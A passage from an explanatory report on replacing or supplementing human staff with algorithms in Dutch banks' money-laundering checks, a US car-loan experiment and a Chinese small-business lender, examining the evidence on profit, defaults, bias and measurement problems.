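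ING has about 6,000 people in the department that checks customers for money laundering, according to NL Times' *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, 950 in the Netherlands* (2026). Even if all 1,250 jobs that ING plans to cut worldwide were in that department, it would lose about a fifth of its staff. NL Times could not establish how far the 1,250 overlaps with an earlier plan to cut 950 Dutch jobs, but Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, counts the 950 as part of the 1,250.

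The unions reacted angrily to ABN AMRO's plan. The union federation CNV said the pursuit of profit growth had driven the cuts. Another federation, FNV, said staff already faced far too much pressure and absenteeism was at a historic high. Workload matters for the quality of review, because the remaining analysts will have less time per case unless AI reduces the work at least as much as the bank reduces staff.

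Jaap van der Molen, ABN AMRO's head of financial crime, called the current approach a "negative business case". Banks spend €1.4 billion a year and their customers an estimated €1 billion on extra paperwork, while the authorities seized about €400 million in criminal assets in 2024. This comparison leaves out any laundering that the checks deter, and some of the seizures may not have resulted from banks' reports. A better comparison would be hard to make because the auditors found no evaluation of what the whole effort achieves.

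### Which tasks go to AI and which stay with people

Banks can use AI to close alerts that look harmless. The bank trains a model on old alerts whose outcomes it knows, and the model estimates how likely a new alert is to lead to a report. The bank chooses a cut-off score, and the system closes all alerts below it without an analyst reading them. Staff check a random sample of the closed alerts. Banks can also use models to raise alerts by scoring all their customers.

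AI may take over much of the preparation as well. Van der Molen expects it to search transaction data and company records, and analysts to verify the results. "On paper you could build an entire case file with AI," he said. ING says technology can automate repetitive parts of its customer checks.

For now, analysts decide whether to file a report. From July 2027, EU rules will also require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions to refuse a customer, end a relationship or block a transaction. The Dutch Banking Association argues that strict quality checks would be essential if banks ever let models file reports by themselves.

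However, closing an alert is also a decision, and the software can make it alone. The bank will learn of most wrongly closed alerts only through its random checks. Suppose a model closes 100,000 alerts a year and 1% of them should have led to a report. The bank would miss 1,000 reports, but a random check of 100 closed alerts would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. The bank would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

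The white paper acknowledges that analysts often have little time for such samples and may review them more quickly, for example without contacting the customer. A bank that cuts too many analysts could therefore stop noticing what its model misses, much as U.S. Bank did when it ended its tests below the cut-off.

Training on old decisions can also preserve old biases. If analysts were too ready to report people with foreign-sounding surnames, a model trained on their reports could learn to keep alerts about those customers open while closing similar alerts about others. The white paper warns of this feedback loop and suggests comparing false positive rates between groups. To do so, a bank needs to know which group each customer belongs to, but EU privacy law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity or religion. The 2027 rules allow it when necessary to combat money laundering, under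 strict safeguards.

### ABN AMRO's fine in 2026

In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for weak monitoring of some of its high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. DNB (2026) gives five customer files as examples, with warning signs such as large cash withdrawals by private individuals, large and frequent commission payments, and possible evasion of sanctions against Russia. ABN AMRO often accepted the customers' explanations without checking them against independent information. It also closed investigations while essential information was missing and did not consistently consider the warning signs together. DNB reduced the fine from €10 million because the bank acknowledged the facts.

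DNB considered these failings structural, but five files chosen as illustrations can't establish how common they were. The files do show that a large staff doesn't guarantee careful review. Meanwhile, some low-risk customers faced very strict checks. In another of the auditors' invented reports, a bank closes a woman's account after she fails to document that €153 from relatives was for her sister's operation in Iraq.

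AI might have helped with some of ABN AMRO's failures, for example by showing an analyst all the warning signs in a file at once. But someone still had to doubt the customer's explanation, ask for evidence and refuse to close the case without it. The banks plan to leave much of that work to a smaller group of analysts. The fine is therefore a better argument for keeping skilled analysts than for keeping all 13,000 jobs.

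DNB's guidance to banks gives monitoring with AI as an example of good practice, and since 2022 DNB has called for checks that match the risk. This could mean less work on the low-risk majority of customers, but DNB expects banks to do more about high-risk ones.

### No measured results so far

No measured results of the automation at these banks have been found. ING expects digitalization and AI to save it roughly €350 million, but this forecast is about costs and does not cover the accuracy of its checks.

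The Dutch Banking Association's white paper explains how a bank could test a model by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's alerts that deserve investigation, and recall is the share of all cases deserving investigation that the model flags. Once a model is in use, a bank can usually measure only precision directly, because it does not know about the cases the model missed.

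The paper gives 95% as an example target for recall. A bank would often calculate recall from cases that its analysts had previously reported. A model could then reach 95% by matching the analysts' past decisions, including the wrong ones, and still miss laundering that they had never noticed.

In July 2027, Dutch banks will start reporting suspicious transactions instead of unusual ones. The number of reports will probably fall for that reason alone, so it will be harder to compare results from before and after automation.

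## A US car-loan company tests its underwriters against an algorithm

The Dutch banks have no measured results from their automation so far, but a US car-loan company does. From 2013, it randomly assigned each loan application to an underwriter or to an algorithm that made the whole decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. This is strong evidence for taking people out of the decision, although it comes from one lender whose customers had poor credit.

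### How a dealer's customer gets a loan

Dealers arrange about 90% of US car loans, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025). After the customer and the dealer agree on a price, the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders at once. Each lender decides whether to bid for the loan and on what terms. The dealer takes the bid that earns the dealership the most, provided the customer will accept it. The winning lender spends several days verifying the borrower's information and then buys the loan from the dealer.

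An underwriter at the company sets a loan's interest rate and its discount, which is the loan's face value minus what the company pays the dealer. The company usually competes with three to ten other lenders, so the underwriter has to judge the borrower's risk while trying not to lose the loan to a rival. A lower rate makes the company's bid more likely to win but the loan less profitable.

The company's customers are mostly subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit records. Their credit scores averaged just under 530 on a scale from 300 to 850. They paid about 19% interest, and nearly a quarter of them defaulted.

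### How the company ran the experiment

Each application had a 50% chance of going to the algorithm instead of an underwriter. From January 2013 to July 2019, about 2 million applications from about 4,000 dealers in 40 states led to roughly 141,000 loans, half from the algorithm and half from underwriters. Dealers and borrowers did not know about the experiment, so they could not steer an application toward either one.

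Underwriters considered each borrower's credit score, income, employment and past bankruptcies, as well as the car. Dealers sometimes gave them extra information that helped a borrower get credit. Underwriters used the company's guidelines to place each borrower in a risk tier, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The algorithm put the risk factors into an equation, with weights taken from a statistical analysis of past defaults.

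The company was therefore comparing underwriters using a coarse table with software using a finer formula. The underwriters might have done better if they had seen the formula's estimate, but the company did not test this.

The company randomly assigned applications to underwriters or the algorithm, but the researchers could compare only the loans it eventually bought, which differed between the two groups. In *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper, 53% of the underwriters' borrowers had been bankrupt before, compared with 34% of the algorithm's. The results therefore combine the effects of choosing borrowers and setting prices, and don't compare identical loans. Indarte (2021), a Wharton researcher who discussed the paper at a conference, wanted data on rejected applicants and more detail on the randomization. Without such data, outsiders cannot fully check that the two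 groups of applications were alike to begin with.

### Measuring profit on loans that are still running

To calculate the profit on a finished loan, the researchers discounted everything the company collected to the date of the loan, then subtracted what the company paid for the loan. They divided this profit by the amount the company paid. If the borrower defaulted, the collections include whatever the company recovered, mainly by repossessing and selling the car.

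About 41% of the loans were still running in July 2019. For these, the researchers estimated the expected profit as

Σ q(d) × [P(d) + R(d)] + [1 − Σ q(d)] × P(all) − I

where q(d) is the chance that the borrower defaults in month d, P(d) the payments received before then, R(d) the amount recovered afterwards, P(all) the payments if the borrower never defaults, and I the amount the company paid. The sums run over the possible months of default, and all payments and recoveries are discounted.

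Jansen and colleagues estimated the default chances with models trained on more than 15 years of the company's earlier loans. The models were only moderately accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, they would rank the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time. The main result does not depend on them, however. Among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term ended within the period covered by the data, the algorithm's profit was 2.5 percentage points higher, almost the same as the 2.7 points for all loans.

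Default was simpler to measure. The researchers checked whether the borrower had defaulted by July 2019. They compared loans made in the same month because newer loans had had less time to default.

### Higher interest rates and fewer defaults

The headline percentages are relative to the underwriters' results. The absolute differences, from the 2020 draft, are smaller.

| Measure | Underwriters | Algorithm |
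|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the amount paid | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Loans in default by July 2019 | 23.7% | 22.1% |
| Loans in default within 36 months | 20.5% | 18.8% |
| Days from car purchase to funding | 11.7 | 11.2 |

The profit estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 3.2 points. The estimate for defaults is less precise, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4 points.

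On an average loan, 2.7 points comes to about $460. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimated a larger gain, roughly $1,000 per loan, at a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring. The company in the experiment already gave its underwriters credit scores and guidelines, so it may have had less left to gain.

Some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying higher interest rates. On a loan of $17,800 over 69 months, both close to the average, the difference in rates costs a borrower a little over $4 a month, or about $300 in total. Higher rates would normally lead to more defaults, by attracting riskier borrowers or making loans harder to repay, but the algorithm's loans had fewer.

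The underwriters charged lower rates but did not make up for the lower profit on each loan by making more loans. Each side received about half the applications and ended up with about half the loans. The data do not show whether the underwriters approved fewer applications and then won more of their bids.

### The incentive to win the bid

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the underwriters' weaker results. The first is that the underwriters' interests differed from the company's. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average commission of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They earned the commission when the contract was made, but default rates on their loans and the algorithm's did not differ noticeably until about two years into the loans. Performance pay may have come too late to discourage underwriters from bidding too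 low.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a company rule about the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the car. If a high-risk borrower's ratio was above 125%, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Just below 125%, the underwriter could offer the same borrower a competitive rate. Risk hardly changes between 124.9% and 125.1%, so a cluster of risky loans just below 125% would suggest that underwriters were using the rule to win bids.

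The researchers found such a cluster. In the 2020 draft, underwriters were 6.4 times more likely than the algorithm to accept loans just below the cutoff. Jansen and colleagues reported in a 2021 presentation that the algorithm's profit lead on these loans was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 overall. Its advantage in defaults within 36 months was also 8 points larger on these loans than on loans with slightly different ratios. The researchers found no sign that underwriters had overstated the car's value, which would also have brought a loan under the cutoff.

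This is good evidence that underwriters exploited the cutoff, but it does not prove that they did it for the commission. Underwriters on a fixed salary might do the same to please a dealer they work with every week. But other research also suggests that pay influences lending decisions. Agarwal and Ben David studied a large US bank that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Jansen and colleagues cite that study as evidence that such pay lowers lending standards and raises defaults.

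The company's guidelines were also partly to blame. A table with tiers gives everyone in a tier the same rate, which is too low for the riskiest borrowers in it. If a rival draws its tiers differently and charges those borrowers more, the company will tend to win the loans it has underpriced. This would happen even if the underwriters were completely honest and followed the table.

### Loans that are hard to judge

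The second explanation is that people struggle to weigh many pieces of hard information at once. If so, underwriters should fall further behind the algorithm on complex loans. The researchers first had to separate complexity from risk, because a borrower who will almost certainly default is very risky but easy to judge. They used loans made before the experiment to build a model that predicted defaults, and looked at which kinds of loans it predicted worst. They then scored each loan in the experiment by the size of the prediction error they expected for that kind of loan.

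The algorithm's profit lead grew as this complexity score rose. Once the researchers accounted for complexity, a higher predicted chance of default made no significant difference to the lead. Underwriters also set less consistent interest rates for similar loans, which fits the idea that they found the information hard to combine.

The published appendix also gives the algorithm's profit lead, in percentage points, for borrowers split into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments).

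| Credit score | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

The lead was about twice as large for the riskiest-looking borrowers as for the safest-looking ones. According to the paper's abstract, people and the machine performed similarly on "low-risk, less complex loans", but the lead in the safest group was 2.64 points, close to the overall average. The claim may hold better for loans sorted by complexity. Many of the borrowers with the best scores in this sample would count as risky at an ordinary bank.

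Indarte questioned whether the two explanations can be separated. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so an underwriter who wants to win bids would also do worst on them. Indarte suggested checking whether the cluster below 125% was larger among complex loans. The answer matters to a lender because it could fix bad incentives by changing how it pays underwriters, but would need better tools or automation to address limited attention.

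### A person or a machine, but never both

The underwriters in this experiment never saw the algorithm's answer, so the experiment did not measure how often they would catch its mistakes or wrongly reverse its correct decisions. An underwriter who makes worse decisions than the algorithm could still improve its results by correcting a few bad mistakes and leaving the rest alone. To test this, a lender would have to show underwriters the algorithm's answer and let them change it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* by giving lenders a slider for adjusting a credit score.

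The results raise doubt about referring loans to a person, which helps only if that person judges them better than the software does. At this company, the underwriters were furthest behind the algorithm on the riskiest and most complex loans, the kind a lender would normally refer. A lender with similar staff, pay and guidelines could lose money by referring those loans.

This concern applies less when information is missing or contradictory. Khoei says car lenders also refer applications to a credit analyst when, for example, the Social Security number does not match the address. The analyst can call the dealer to find out what happened. The experiment gives little reason to doubt that such calls are useful.

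### Thin files, other loans and the pandemic

About 6,300 of the loans, or 4.5%, have no credit score in the data, probably because many of these borrowers had thin files, which are credit records with too little history to reveal much. The tests by credit score leave these loans out, so the experiment is much better evidence about people with a bad credit history than about people with hardly any. More data of the usual kind may not help people with thin files much. Research quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Recent Studies from Federal Reserve Bank of Boston Add New Data* found that adding standard credit variables to a core set improved predictions only marginally.

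By contrast, the World Economic Forum (2014) described a study of about 32,000 borrowers in which the average loan officer added annual profit worth three times their own pay, compared with an algorithm that used only hard information. Loan officers may add more where soft information matters, as it can in small-business lending. The Chinese lender in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, for example, has staff interview small-business borrowers. Indarte also doubted that the car-loan results would apply to products where borrowers more often choose to stop paying. People need their cars to get to work, so a higher interest rate may cause fewer defaults on car loans than on other debts.

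The experiment also ended before the COVID-19 pandemic. Khoei studied new-car loans at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, which automated more decisions above certain credit scores. Khoei compared loans just above and below those cutoffs and found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within 36 months.

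That figure is hard to take literally, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults to estimate the effect. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it agrees with Khoei's comparison of whole lenders. In that comparison, 36-month default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 points relative to lenders that also used underwriters. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the lenders could have contributed.

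At the fully automated lenders, defaults rose most among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. In calmer years, the algorithm's lead had been largest among borrowers with low scores. Khoei argues that underwriters knew about layoffs and knew that credit scores were temporarily inflated, while the models still relied on older data. The gap near the cutoffs later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

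### Fair treatment

The data do not record borrowers' race, so Jansen and colleagues used the racial makeup of the dealership's zip code. The algorithm's share of loans did not differ significantly between areas with more and fewer Black or Asian workers. It was slightly higher in areas with more Hispanic workers, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other characteristics. The algorithm's profit advantage over the underwriters was also about the same across these areas.

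These tests are too weak to show that either the underwriters or the algorithm treated borrowers fairly. A dealership's zip code is a poor guide to an individual customer's race, and the people most likely to have suffered discrimination may be among the rejected applicants, whom the researchers could not observe. Equal extra profit in every area is also weak evidence of fairness, because the company could earn it by overcharging some borrowers. To test for fairness, a lender would have to compare approval rates and interest rates for applicants with similar risk.

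### What happened to the underwriters

The available versions of the paper do not report whether anyone lost their job. According to a footnote in the 2020 draft, the company sent more loans to the algorithm near the end of the period because its managers had become more confident in it. That presumably left the underwriters with less work and less commission. Saving on their pay was a minor benefit, because the $41 commission is less than a tenth of the estimated $460 in extra profit per loan, which excludes any such savings.

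Not all other car lenders have followed. Khoei found that Capital One and CarMax relied almost entirely on automated decisions, while Nissan's finance company still had people underwrite more than half of its loans and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. During the pandemic, lenders that used both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Khoei attributes this small shift to the fact that underwriters were already busy and new ones take time to hire and train. The fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send loans to.

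## A Chinese small-business lender removes its loan officers and brings new ones in

The US car-loan company sent more applications to its algorithm as its managers came to trust it. A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang went further and took people out of its loan decisions in 2021. About two and a half years later, it hired new loan officers to decide on the model's recommendations. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (April 2026), Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao estimate that these officers made the average loan slightly more profitable, although they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. The estimate depends on how the same borrowers would have behaved on the terms the model recommended, which nobody observed.

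### Why the company brought people back

The company has lent to small business owners since 2016. Until 2020, loan officers judged each applicant from financial records and from soft information such as the person's business reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model decided every application with no human involvement. Since then, officers have made the decisions, with a recommendation from the model.

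The researchers partly attribute the return of loan officers to a new cap on interest rates, which was 24% for this company. A lender that can charge any rate can accept very risky borrowers, because the interest from those who repay covers the losses on those who don't. Under a cap, some borrowers are too risky at any permitted rate. The company also faced more competition and wanted to lend to a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

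By 2024 the push for growth may have been the more important reason. The model recommended an average rate of 18.15% for the loans in the study, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so few of its recommendations could have been close to 24%.

The interest rate cap may soon constrain the lender more. According to Caixin's *Beijing Tightens Grip on Consumer Loans With Tougher Rate Caps* (2026), Chinese authorities set targets in December 2025 for small-loan companies. By the end of 2027, all their new loans must cost no more than four times the loan prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending. At a prime rate of 3%, the limit would be 12%. The lender's officers charged an average of 14.5% in 2024, so if the targets cover the lender, it would have to cut its rates or turn away more borrowers.

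The company hired experienced officers from other financial institutions rather than rehiring its former staff. Its history doesn't show that full automation had failed, because the researchers have no loan results from the earlier phases and the company was changing its customers as well as its method.

### From application to written decision

A business owner applies through the company's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps fill in the form and collects the financial statements. The model combines these with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of the applicant's spending. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term.

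The company assigns the application to a loan officer at random, so officers cannot pick easy cases or friends. The loan officer meets online with the applicant and the customer officer, typically for about 30 minutes. The loan officer then approves or refuses the loan, sets its terms, and must write down the reasons and what the meeting added. An approved loan is a line of credit that the average client draws on four times.

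Officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, or about three per working day. The meetings for those loans alone would have taken each officer about 400 hours. The total workload was larger, but the paper does not report how many applications the officers refused.

The officers changed the model's terms a great deal. The table compares their terms with the model's for the 18,490 loans in the study, which 24 officers approved in 2024.

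| Average terms | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model has approved. Much of the officers' work is therefore reconsidering applicants the model would have refused.

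### How the researchers measured an officer's contribution

Unlike in the car-loan experiment, every application went through both the model and a person, so the researchers had to estimate what the model would have earned by itself. They define the officer's contribution to a loan as

(profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount lent

The researchers calculate profit much as the car-loan study did. For the loan the officer made, they use the payments the company received. For the loan the model would have made, they assume that the borrower would have drawn money in proportion to the credit limit and repaid the same share of what they drew. If the model set half the officer's limit, they halve the drawings and the repayments of principal.

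They then apply the model's interest rate. If the model recommended refusal, they assume the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average rate on loans approved in the previous month.

In an invented example, the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 18% and the officer approves 160,000 yuan at 15%. The borrower draws the full limit and owes all principal and interest after one year. Ignoring discounting, the officer's loan earns 24,000 yuan if the borrower repays, while the model's would have earned 18,000. The officer's contribution is 6,000 yuan, or 3.75% of the amount lent.

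Now suppose the borrower defaults and the company recovers only 90% of the principal and no interest. The company loses 16,000 yuan on the officer's loan. The method assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the model's smaller loan, losing the company 10,000 yuan. But the borrower may have defaulted because the officer lent too much.

| What happens to the invented loan | Profit on officer's terms | Profit on model's terms | Officer's contribution |
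|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | 24,000 | 18,000 | +3.75% |
| Borrower defaults, and would have defaulted on the smaller loan | −16,000 | −10,000 | −3.75% |
| Borrower defaults, but would have repaid the smaller loan | −16,000 | 18,000 | −21.25% |

The researchers' method would report −3.75% in both cases of default. It could therefore miss most of the damage from an officer's worst decisions.

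### A small average gain and a wide spread

By this measure, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the model's. That is 1,044 yuan, or 8.6%, more profit, but the officers approved 27% more credit to earn it. The profit figures leave out the officers' pay, which the paper does not report. The calculation discounts payments at the rate Chinese banks charge each other, which is probably lower than the rate a small lender pays to borrow.

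The officers' contribution averaged 0.21% of the amount lent, or 210 yuan on a loan of 100,000. The standard deviation was about 6.2 percentage points, roughly thirty times the average. On half of the loans, the contribution was between −1.8% and 3.6%. The largest losses were bigger than the largest gains, with contributions ranging from −23.6% to 11.4% after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% at each end.

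The difference in loan size alone statistically explains 37% of this variation. This results partly from the method, which assumes that the borrower would have repaid the model's version of the loan in the same way as the actual one. If the borrower repays with interest, the larger loan will usually earn more. Approving someone the model had refused was also associated with a higher contribution, but not after the researchers accounted for the loan's amount, rate and term.

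### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

The researchers examined when officers contributed more or less than usual. To identify soft information, three research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, and the researchers trained a language model on the results to sort the rest. The effects below are in percentage points of the amount lent, so an effect of 0.46 means 460 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

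| Circumstance | Share of loans | Effect on officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family would support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discusses the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
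| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer requests documents the model has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Working hours around a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Peak hours for approvals | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The soft information was often something a form would miss. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another recorded that two daughters with little debt were willing to support the business. But officers write these comments to justify their decisions, so they may sometimes decide first and then come up with a persuasive story.

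Personal ties had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Officers from the borrower's home province contributed a full point less than usual, even though they might know more about the person. The company assigns applications at random, so officers could not have sought out these borrowers. The researchers attribute the difference to leniency, for example in the interest rate.

In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues found a related gap between how much loan officers lent to local and nonlocal borrowers relative to the value of their collateral. The gap shrank substantially when officers could adjust an algorithm's default decision, but giving them a credit score as advice made no discernible difference.

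Pressure to meet targets was much more common than personal ties. The company displays each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. The researchers counted officers as under pressure if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time during the previous week. Officers who are behind have a reason to approve doubtful applicants, although they could also be behind because they had unusually difficult cases that morning.

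The remote-area result concerns the information loan officers receive. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers periodically to make sure they don't misrepresent applications, but may travel less often to distant provinces such as Yunnan and Gansu. A loan officer who trusts a misleading file can make a bad decision even after a careful meeting.

The researchers treat two circumstances as signs of algorithm aversion. The first is lending to people who already have loans elsewhere, whom the officer's dashboard marks with a special tag. Judging these borrowers means combining a lot of hard information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) had found that a machine learning model did this substantially better than loan officers, also at a small-business lender. The second is asking for documents the model has already processed. One officer told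 the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". Officers may also change recommendations to show that the company still needs them.

However, neither sign is direct evidence of what officers thought of the model. An officer might ask to see a bank statement because something in the meeting sounded wrong. Borrowers with several loans may also be more likely to have trouble repaying, and that alone would lower the contribution of an officer who had raised the credit limit.

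The researchers used the busiest hours of the day (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and the working hours just before and after public holidays as proxies for mental fatigue, which they did not measure directly. Officers start at 8 a.m., so the poorer decisions between 10 and 11 may have more to do with haste than fatigue.

The University of Cambridge describes a study that found a different daily pattern, in which bank credit officers approved fewer loans around midday. The researchers attributed this to tired officers refusing loans as the safer option, and one of them, Tobias Baer, recommended regular breaks. If tired officers at the Chinese company also refused more people, the profit figures would not include that harm, because they cover only approved loans.

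The twelve circumstances, the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity together explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so a manager who knew all of them would still have little idea whether the officer had improved a particular loan.

### The new evaluation rule of July 2024

Until mid-2024, officers received an individually negotiated salary and a bonus, and their evaluations did not explicitly consider how the loans turned out. From July 1, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. The researchers compared the two halves of the year and found six changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

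| Circumstance | Effect, January to June | Effect, July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Family would support the borrower | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Peak hours for approvals | 0.00 | −0.60 |

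An officer who will be marked down for defaults has good reason to stop doing favors and to find out whether a borrower's family would help. This fits the improvements in the first three rows. But the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation, and officers could still see on the screen when they were falling behind, so they now had to work quickly and avoid defaults.

The researchers suggest that greater responsibility for quality also made the work more tiring and led officers to rely less on the model. Both effects are plausible. People accountable for a result may prefer to trust their own judgment, even on loans where the model does better.

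The improvements were smaller overall than they look, because few loans involved a hometown tie or a remote customer officer. Averaged over all loans, they come to about 0.15 points. The increase in harm from falling behind colleagues, which affected 41% of loans, comes to about 0.14 points and nearly cancels them. The paper does not give the officers' average contribution before and after July, so it is unclear whether the new rule improved their decisions overall.

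The rule also may not have caused all of these changes. The company applied it to everyone at once, which left no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan department from the department that solicits applications. One executive had run both. The study also excludes loans with drawings that were not yet due when the researchers collected the data. This probably removed more loans from the second half of the year, and those that remained may have had unusually short terms.

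### How far to trust the estimated profit

Miao Liu, who wrote the earlier study of loan officers, discussed *The Value of Man in AI + Man* and was most troubled by its assumption that a borrower is equally likely to default on the model's terms and the officer's. If so, the model's choice of amount, rate and term contains no useful information about risk, even though the company built the model to assess risk. The assumption is even harder to accept for the 61% of loans that the model would have refused. When one of those borrowers defaults, the method assigns the same poor repayment to the people who would supposedly have received the money instead.

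The researchers repeated their analysis using only loans that did not default, and most of the results held. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because it excludes the loans where an officer's generosity could have done the most damage.

The assumption about borrowing matters too. In the researchers' worked example, based on a real loan, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew only 100,000. The method assumes that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model's limit, and on this basis it calculates that the officer added 2.44% of the amount lent.

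But the model's limit would have covered the whole 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had drawn that amount at the model's higher rate, the estimated profit would have doubled from 3,491 to 6,982 yuan, more than the 5,933 the company actually earned. The officer's contribution would then have been about −1.05%.

The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more, but this could be because officers give higher limits to people who need more money. They also tested the alternative assumption, that borrowers would draw the same amount as long as the model's limit allowed it. Most of the effects weakened, and those of peak hours and holidays were no longer statistically significant. They do not report the average contribution under this alternative, so the overall gain of 0.21% might not hold.

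Another bias could favor the model. Officers may offer lower rates because a competitor would otherwise win the customer. The method assumes that borrowers would have accepted the model's rate, but some might have borrowed elsewhere and earned the company nothing.

The effects of falling behind colleagues, remote customer officers, borrowers' other loans and explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flow kept the same direction in every version of the analysis, although some of the results for explanations were only weakly significant. The evidence on fatigue is much less solid, and its effects disappeared when the researchers analyzed actual profit while controlling for the model's estimated profit.

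Liu suggested avoiding the estimate where possible and using outcomes that the company observed, such as late payments. There should be enough of these, since about 16% of the loans in the study went into default, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late. The company nearly always recovered the principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. The profit measure doesn't include the harm this does to the borrower.

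### The borrowers the company refused

The study's data include no refused applications because, the researchers say, Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about them. They argue that this does not affect their conclusions, because officers rarely refuse applicants whom the model approves. In almost all the missing cases, then, the officer and the model would have agreed, leaving no difference to measure.

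But the data leave out any good borrowers whom the officer refused, whether the model had approved or refused them, so the study cannot give a catch rate or a wrongful reversal rate.

Liu also said that the missing cases could distort the comparisons between approved loans. Officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when they hear something favorable, such as a promise of family support. The data would then leave out applicants whose similar promises the officers did not believe, making such promises look more valuable than they are. Liu asked how many applicants the model approved and officers refused. If they made up less than 5%, the concern would be small, but at 20 to 30% the researchers would need to be considerably more cautious.

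This problem affects nearly all research on lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the established term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. It cites research showing that testing a credit algorithm only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithm is for all applicants.

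The missing group can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lender, with 53,367 loans and 337,277 refused applications. About 46% of all applications had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub made no loans in that range, so researchers could not use the results of approved borrowers with similar scores as a guide.

Officers' meetings with applicants make the problem harder, because two applicants may look identical in the data even though an officer refused one after an evasive answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when decision-makers see information the algorithm lacks, researchers may be able to establish only a range for how the algorithm compares with them.

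A randomized trial would remove the need to guess what the model's terms would have earned. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that gives an AI assistant to a random group of loan officers, with an end date of September 2026. Experiments that encourage staff to disagree with a machine also use random assignment. Such trials do not show how refused applicants would have repaid. To learn that, a lender would have to approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and accept the losses on those who did not pay.

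## Three field experiments that let staff change the machine's answer

Unlike the study of the Chinese lender, three field experiments randomly varied which staff could change the machine's answer, what information they got, or whether customers learned that a person took part. The experiments involved companies that sell on credit, microloan evaluators and a German savings bank. In the first two settings, staff seem to have improved on the machine in some cases. The savings bank's advisors did not make the advice more accurate, but customers were more likely to follow it when they knew a banker had worked on it.

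### A slider for adjusting credit lines

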